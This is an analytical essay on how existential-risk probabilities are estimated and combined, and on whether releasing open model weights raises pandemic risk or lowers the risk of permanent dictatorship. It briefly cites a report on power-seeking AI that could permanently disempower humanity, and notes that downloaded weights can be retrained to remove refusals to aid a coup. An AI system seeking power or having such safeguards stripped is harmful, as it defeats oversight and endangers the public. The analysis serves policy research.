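Psychologists have found that people generally overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, averaging many people's answers doesn't necessarily remove the bias. One reason is that errors near the end of a scale are lopsided. Someone who should say 0.01% can easily say 5% by mistake, but can't say less than zero.

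*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some people assume a bigger denominator means a bigger risk. They could think Clare's estimate of 1 in 330 for permanent totalitarianism is higher than Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The two estimates are much harder to confuse when written as 3 in 1,000 and 33 in 1,000.

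### Errors from multiplying steps

A decomposition estimate can go wrong even if each step looks sensible. For an outcome that requires steps A, B and C, the full calculation is

P(outcome) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) + P(other routes)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A has happened. Estimators often leave out the last term, which makes the result too low.

Forecasters can also underestimate the later steps in a chain of events because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities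 should have been higher. At 80% per stage, the estimate would have been about 26%.

Treating the steps as independent when they aren't can make an estimate too high or too low. Two steps that each have a 50% chance have a 25% chance of both happening if they are independent, 50% if they always happen together, and zero if each rules out the other. Both kinds of dependence are plausible for permanent dystopia. If technology made it easy to entrench a regime, more leaders would try and more of them would succeed. But an open attempt at domination might unite other countries against the regime and make success less likely.

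A report by Joe Carlsmith, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, shows how much can depend on the method. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for a group of superforecasters to review the report and give their own figures:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
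|---|---|---|
| Building AI capable of strategic planning becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
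| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability reported | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the last three. Multiplying their six probabilities gives 0.2%, but the group's reported overall probability was 1%.

Combining answers from different people can produce such a gap even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 20% and 80%, the second 80% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' overall estimates are 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, warn about this problem in surveys that ask about steps separately.

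When asked about the risk more directly, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070. If AGI arrived by then, they thought there was a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4%. The later deadline accounts for some of the difference from 1%, and routes to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's six steps may account for some of the rest.

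The result also depends on whether the estimator breaks catastrophe or survival into steps. One earlier reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who put the risk above 77%, objected that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If humanity had to pass six tests and had an 80% chance of passing each, it would survive 26% of the time. An estimator who lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe will tend to get a lower risk than one who lists what must go right for survival. Clare used the first method for permanent dystopia.

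Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

The reasoning behind a calculation may be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Allowing for a flawed argument gives

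P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Fodor puts the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 500,000. If there is a 10% chance that his argument is badly flawed, and the risk would then be 1%, the total risk is about 0.1%, or 500 times his figure. The same 10% doubt would lower Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 only from 3.3% to 3%, even if the risk were zero whenever Ord was wrong. A very low estimate therefore needs a much more reliable argument than a moderately high one.

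The 1% in this example is itself a guess, and it accounts for nearly all of the answer. Modesty alone is not a good reason to choose a high figure. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes puts the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption in the next fifty years at 5%, because he thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure there won't be one. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Not knowing much about an event is a reason to be unsure of its probability, but most events that nobody knows much about are still very unlikely.

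### Who answers, and whose numbers they have seen

The results of catastrophic risk surveys depend heavily on who agrees to take part. Karger calls the tournament's experts a convenience sample of people interested enough to spend months forecasting. He thinks some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks, so those who took part may not have been unusually worried. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Since we don't know the size of either effect, the true risk may not lie between the two groups' medians.

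Specialists from outside the field may reject the question altogether. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished interviews in which David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and went through the properties such a disease would need. The experts then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well, though one still insisted that public health measures would always be sufficient. None of them wanted to be quoted, because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations. Surveys that rely on volunteers probably miss many such experts.

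Among AI experts, those who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them. These explanations are hard to separate in an extreme case, the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5% for a similar question without that assumption.

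People also copy each other's numbers. During the 2022 tournament, Karger saw one expert say they based their forecasts on Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) say Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which they consider a questionable way to judge whether AI is an existential risk. Similar numbers in a survey, a book and a tournament could therefore all reflect the same opinion. titotal thinks this is how a prominent researcher's first guess about a new danger can become the moderate, respectable position. If the researcher had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the consensus might have formed around 0.1%.

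Copying greatly reduces the value of a large sample. If n people's errors have a correlation of r with one another, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, eighteen estimates are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and 241 are worth 2.0. Nobody has measured the correlation for existential risk, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows why adding more people from the same circle soon stops helping.

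Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the standard survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment to AI models from 33 developers and collected 241 answers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The models almost never chose malicious use as the most likely cause, although Kauk defined it to include both AI-assisted bioterrorism and the use of AI for surveillance and censorship.

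Some risk researchers hope that AI models could stand in for human experts, who are scarce and expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants were encouraged that some models' risk estimates correlate well with human ones. But when groups of experts disagree, a model that agrees with one group may still be wrong.

One person's estimates of different risks aren't fully independent. Participants in the 2022 tournament who thought one risk was high tended to think the others were high too. Karger suggests they may have had different views about how fragile the world is, and those views could reflect real insight or just temperament. If a pessimist gives high figures for both dictatorship and pandemics, the second figure adds less evidence than it seems to.

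### The case for using numbers anyway

titotal thinks the uncertainty is so large that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The main argument on the other side is that people who avoid numbers still act on beliefs about probability, and nobody can see what those beliefs are. Karger observes that hearings and workshops on AI policy generally take for granted that the risks are big enough to matter, but that hardly anyone says how big they think the risks are.

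He cites a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he remembers it, Khan said she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction. Asked whether that meant a probability of zero, she said maybe 15%. Most people who heard only the word "optimist" would have guessed a much lower figure, and some self-described pessimists would put their own estimate much lower too.

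Forecasters are also harder to hold to account when they use vague words than when they write down a number such as 70%. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) suggests that a forecaster who said there was a "fair chance" of something will remember having meant a high probability if it happens and a low one if it doesn't.

A rough number can also be informative. As an example, titotal notes that most people don't know the population of Tanzania, but they do know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and a guess uses that knowledge. This works less well for the probability of extinction, because general knowledge doesn't provide a useful lower limit. In one survey titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

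The estimates are much more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right. Clare published three probabilities and multiplied them, so readers could object to a particular step, and 80,000 Hours raised the result a hundredfold. An estimate that can change so much is fragile. But if Clare had written only that permanent totalitarianism was "very unlikely", he and his critics might never have noticed how much they disagreed.

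### Which risk has better evidence?

The evidence on engineered pandemics is clearly better than the evidence on permanent dystopia. Researchers know how often natural pandemics have happened and roughly how many people they killed. They can also study laboratory escapes, state weapons programmes and attacks by groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. Several surveys since 2008 have covered human-caused outbreaks, and Active Site's trial tested part of what AI might contribute. Forecasters lowered their estimates when the trial's results came out. No comparable experiment exists for permanent dystopia.

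No permanent worldwide dystopia has ever happened. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note that unique events have no reference class, a set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Past totalitarian regimes are the closest cases, but there were few of them and none was permanent or worldwide. The few published probabilities are individual guesses. Thorstad's complaint that Ord's chapter on pandemics doesn't justify his estimate of 1 in 30 would apply at least as strongly to the dystopia estimates.

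Permanent dystopia is harder to define than extinction. A pandemic that leaves no survivors is extinction whatever one's values, but Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody can identify a dystopia without first deciding what is morally valuable. They also argue that terms such as "humanity's potential" are too ambiguous for a risk assessment that others could repeat. For instance, they ask how much potential humanity would have to lose, and how certain the permanence would have to be. One answer they mention is to start with dystopias that almost every moral view condemns.

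However, the advantage for pandemics shrinks as the death toll rises. In their review of published estimates, Beard and colleagues describe two calculations of the risk that research on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Terrorism is even better documented, with over 13,000 recorded attacks that follow a fairly clear pattern up to a few thousand deaths. titotal extended this pattern to the whole human population, got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within fifty years, and advised readers not to take the result seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extrapolation covers another seven.

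Evidence about power grabs also becomes scarcer as the outcome becomes more extreme. Historians can count hundreds of coups, though few in rich democracies and none with advanced AI. No coup has led to permanent control of the world. The estimated 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths therefore rests on considerably more evidence than either the 1 in 30 estimate for a civilisation-ending pandemic or the 0.3% estimate for permanent totalitarianism.

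Because the evidence on dystopia is poor, the true risk could be far higher or lower than the published figures, and a good argument should be able to change a reader's estimate a great deal. Ord's estimate for pandemics is about eleven times Clare's for dystopia, but another revision as large as Clare's first one could make the dystopia estimate the larger of the two.

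## Can these numbers decide whether to release model weights?

The published probabilities aren't enough to decide whether to release model weights, because almost all of them are estimates of total risk, and the decision depends on how much a release would change that risk. None of the estimates for dystopia or coups measures how much a release would lower the chance of lock-in. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate comes closest to measuring how much a release would raise the chance of an epidemic, but it covers the combined effect of closed weights, jailbreak protection and DNA screening.

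OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows that a capable model can pose little marginal risk. When OpenAI tested the larger model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as the larger gpt-oss model, so someone who wanted this kind of help could already download it.

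### A break-even rule

Let D be the fall in the probability of lock-in that a release causes, B the rise in the probability of a human-caused epidemic, and s the number of times worse lock-in is than the epidemic. If these were the only two effects, the rule would favour release when

D × s > B

or, equivalently, when s is greater than B / D. If a release lowered the chance of lock-in by 0.1 percentage points and raised the chance of an epidemic by 1 point, only someone who considered lock-in more than ten times as bad should support it.

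No forecaster can supply s, because it is a moral judgement. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might choose a fairly small number, while someone who gives equal weight to every future generation might choose one in the millions. The rule also leaves out cyberattacks, AI takeover and the economic benefits of open models, any of which could matter more than the two risks it includes.

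For illustration, suppose closed weights account for a quarter of the benefit that experts expected from the full set of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25% a year without those safeguards and 0.4% with them. A quarter of that difference is about 0.21 percentage points a year, or 2.1 points over ten years.

Clare puts the total risk of permanent totalitarianism at 0.3% over roughly a century. If one release removed all of that risk, s would have to exceed 2.1 / 0.3, or about 7. No release could remove more, so 7 is the lowest possible break-even value for anyone who accepts both the 0.3% and the 2.1 points. If the release removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even value would be about 70.

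If release removed a quarter of the 10% risk that Davidson guesses for an American coup, D would be 2.5 percentage points and s would need to be only 0.85 to break even. But s would then compare an epidemic with a coup that might not last. If about 3% of coups led to permanent totalitarianism, which is roughly the ratio of Clare's figure to Davidson's, the same release would lower the risk of lock-in by 0.075 points, and the break-even value of s would be 28.

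The table shows how the required s moves with each guess:

| Share of the drop due to closed weights, and period | All of Clare's 0.3% removed | A tenth of Clare's 0.3% removed | A quarter of Davidson's 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, ten years | 1.4 | 14 | 0.17 |
| 25%, ten years | 7 | 71 | 0.85 |
| 75%, ten years | 21 | 210 | 2.6 |
| 25%, one year | 0.7 | 7 | 0.09 |

The highest value is about 2,500 times the lowest. Published research does not rule out any of the four shares or periods, so supporters and opponents of a release can each choose a row that supports their position. The one-year row matters because better open models may soon replace the released one, which would then add little to the risk.

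B in the example is probably too high for a single release. It assumes AI far more useful to novices than the mid-2025 models in Active Site's trial. It also applies to a rule that would keep all the most capable models closed, and one more open model adds much less risk if similar ones are already public. But such a model also does little to spread power. If B and D both shrink by a factor of ten, the break-even s stays the same. A developer who publishes weights to prevent tyranny therefore can't justify the release just by showing that it adds very little biological risk.

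A very large s doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who cares almost entirely about permanent catastrophes should also count the extra epidemics that would end in extinction. The ratios from the 2008 survey imply that about one in 50 would. If extinction and permanent dictatorship are equally bad, the release must lower the chance of lock-in by more than

2.1 × 1/50 ≈ 0.04 percentage points

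which is about a seventh of Clare's total. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption of one in 10,000, less than a thousandth of his total would be enough. At that level, almost any reduction in the risk of lock-in would justify the release, provided there is a reduction at all.

### Does releasing weights spread power?

If a release makes lock-in more likely, D is negative and no value of s can justify the release under the rule. Researchers and developers disagree about whether D is positive.

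Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an early case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if governments restrict open models, only groups that can afford to train their own or are willing to steal one will have the most powerful technology. Those groups could become more powerful than any state, and large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. Davidson and colleagues worry about exclusive access for a similar reason. If everyone had AI that was good at strategy, hacking and weapons design, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

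Restricting access also gives someone the power to decide who gets it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons but objects to letting a handful of companies choose who can work with the best models. His example is an Anthropic policy, reversed after criticism, that could silently make answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. A company can't silently change a model that people run on their own computers.

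In July 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and other companies signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It says that open weights strengthen competition and keep AI's gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

However, most of the letter is about markets. Cheaper models and a wider choice of suppliers could make it harder for a few companies to get extremely rich, which matters for the gradual loss of democratic control that Hadshar describes. They do much less to stop a president who commands an automated army. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also lists distributing decision-making power as a benefit of open models, but cautions that some of the benefits may be smaller in practice.

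The simplest objection is that the most dangerous systems will stay private whether or not others are released. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Amodei writes that the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to withhold their strongest hacking and military research abilities for safety reasons, and to release less dangerous ones only after a delay. Citizens would have an older and weaker model to use against whoever controls the newest one. In this case, D would be close to zero but not negative.

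It could become negative because people who want power can download models too. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* points out that armed forces already use open models in combat drones in Ukraine and the Middle East. The post adds that North Korea, Iran and Russia may never be able to train a leading model themselves. People who want power can also use open models for propaganda. Tse and colleagues note that a company can mark a closed model's output as AI-generated, but anyone running an open model can remove the marks.

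Open weights also weaken some of the protections against coups. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and to enforce this in contracts with governments. They think a leader acting alone would find it hard to remove technically enforced terms of service. But a leader who downloads the weights can retrain the model to obey without the developer's consent.

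These arguments can all be right, but about different countries. In the United States, where the leading AI companies are, open models might reduce the advantage of the head of a company who was planning a coup. In a dictatorship that could not have built such a model itself, they might strengthen the government more than its opponents. Neither Clare's estimate nor Davidson's clearly covers the second case.

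A list of signatories is poor evidence about D because many of the people making public statements about open weights have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published on 22 July, reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and noted that such companies stand to benefit if open models face more scrutiny. Five days later, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had joined the open letter and Anthropic had not. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models.

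### How far behind are open models?

The best open model is about three months behind the best public closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index of general ability on 3 December. The leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

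Other measurements give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported an average lag of four months in May 2026, and a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured a cyber gap of six to ten months, compared with four to seven months in its July estimate.

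Test scores may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The comparisons also leave out abilities that matter for a coup. Davidson and colleagues list the most useful as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and only cyber offence is measured separately.

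At present, a lag of a few months doesn't make an enormous difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months and calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. Citizens with the weaker model would be at a disadvantage but far from helpless. But companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company chief's lead over the public is longer than the published gap. If a company used a model internally for three months before selling access to it, a three-month public lag would become six months. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to speed up AI research, after which a few months could separate systems with vastly different abilities. An open model with the same lag as in 2026 might then do almost nothing to check a company chief's power, even if it had done so well before.

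The lag also affects B, because it gives people time to see what closed models can do before anyone can download an open model with the same abilities. Scott Alexander applies this argument to AI takeover in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks that if closed models are under control, the world will have about six months to prepare for open ones that aren't.

For misuse by terrorists, he relies more on a political response. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first small AI-assisted attack would then frighten governments into banning open weights, long before anyone could wipe out a town. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one before AI makes them far more effective.

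Another problem with waiting for a warning is that a ban would stop the next release but couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. Alexander's plan works only if the models available at the time of the first attack can't help someone cause an epidemic.

Supporters of open weights argue that access also helps defenders, which could make B smaller or negative. The Nvidia letter says that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because criminals can change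 tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

That dispute is about hacking, and biology is probably less favourable to defenders. A company can install a software fix quickly, but it takes time to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and then vaccinate billions of people. Amodei fears that capable models could help an attacker quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He says developers should settle the question by testing models before release instead of assuming an answer. One small warning sign is CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison.

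### How the two risks affect each other

The rule treats epidemics and dictatorship as separate outcomes, but an epidemic could lead to a dictatorship. Davidson and colleagues think a pandemic might prompt a head of state to deploy AI systems quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight from the courts, the legislature or the public. Hastily adopted systems are more likely to obey the leader instead of the law. The crackdown that Alexander predicts after a small attack would also leave only governments and a few companies in control of advanced AI, which is what supporters of open weights wanted to prevent.

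Caplan worries that fear of catastrophe will lead people to build a world government, and international responses carry that risk. 80,000 Hours shares the worry but thinks strong global institutions may still be necessary, and is unsure how to weigh the two. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, is about what would be needed if new technologies turned out to have some chance of destroying the world. People often cite it as a call for global surveillance, which 80,000 Hours considers a misreading.

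To include this effect, let k be the increase in the chance of lock-in if an epidemic happens. The rule becomes

(D − k × B) × s > B

Caplan's conditional estimates are among the few that could help estimate k. He gives a 25% chance of a thousand-year totalitarian world government if the number of countries falls to one, and 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. Suppose, again for illustration, that an epidemic made a single world government 10 percentage points more likely. k would be about 2.5%, and the 2.1-point rise in epidemic risk would add about 0.05 points to the risk of lock-in. If the release otherwise removed all of Clare's 0.3%, the break-even s would rise from 7 to about 8.5. If it removed only a tenth of that 0.3%, the release would make lock-in more likely overall, and no value of s would be high enough to break even.

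Ten points is surely far too much for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, since COVID-19 killed far more and no world government followed. Caplan's numbers are also his beliefs about two kinds of future, not measurements of what would happen if someone merged the world's countries. A world united by conquest would probably be more dangerous than one united by treaty. Still, the calculation shows that a small benefit to political freedom could disappear if the release led to even one badly handled emergency.

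Concentration of power can also affect the risk from bioweapons. It might make them easier to control, but 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to gain power could lead governments and companies to take bigger risks. A country that expected a rival to gain permanent control might consider threats or weapons it would otherwise reject, perhaps including biological ones.

### Options between open and closed

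Governments and developers have more than two choices, and some could lower one risk without greatly weakening protection against the other. An outright American ban seems unlikely for now. Mozilla says Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and Amodei says Anthropic has never asked for one. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

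*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common standard for deciding when to publish the weights of an advanced model. It proposes several levels of openness, with each model's level based on a rigorous risk assessment and on how safe the developer has shown it to be. Models with little dangerous ability could then stay open, so B would fall mostly where it is highest. The effect on D depends on whether the abilities that help people resist a dictator are the same ones that make a model fail the assessment. A model could lack detailed knowledge of viruses and still be useful to journalists and opposition parties, but hacking skill is harder to classify because defenders need it too.

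Delaying a release lowers B by giving developers time for testing and governments time to prepare. It also lowers D, because the public gets an older model. A six-month delay might remove little of the political benefit while AI improves at its present pace, but it could remove nearly all of it if AI began to improve itself quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, so another six months' delay would have put it about eight months behind. The delay would also have to apply to competitors, or people would download another model.

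Another option is to share the strongest systems with selected institutions instead of the public. 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to legislatures and auditors when wider release would be unsafe, and Davidson and colleagues recommend several independent recipients. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also favors giving different branches of government the best AI. B would rise only slightly, mainly through theft or misuse by insiders. D could be larger than for an open release, because a legislature could use the newest system to examine what a president or company was doing, whereas an open release would give the public only what developers were willing to publish.

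This depends on the recipients remaining independent. Hadshar points out that measures against one kind of power grab can make another easier. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but might help officials abuse their position. Checking AI systems for secret loyalties could even prevent a well-meaning company from disabling systems that a government is misusing. A ruler could also cut off a legislature's access. Nobody can take back published weights, which makes open release dangerous where engineered pandemics are concerned but is an advantage against a dictator.

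Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities and other institutions would share public and private funding, computing power and access to leading models. He admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons would spread expertise and give more independent scientists a chance to find problems. With thousands of users, it would probably raise B more than giving access only to legislators and auditors would, but much less than letting anyone download the model.

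Governments can also lower B without deciding anything about weights. Mandatory DNA screening would make attacks harder whichever model the attacker used. Better protective equipment could reduce both risks, because it would limit the damage from an attack and, as 80,000 Hours notes, make it harder to coerce a country by threatening it with biological weapons. If screening alone would achieve most of the reduction experts expected from the combined safeguards, open weights would add much less risk than the 0.21 percentage points a year in the example. Even a small positive D might then justify a release.
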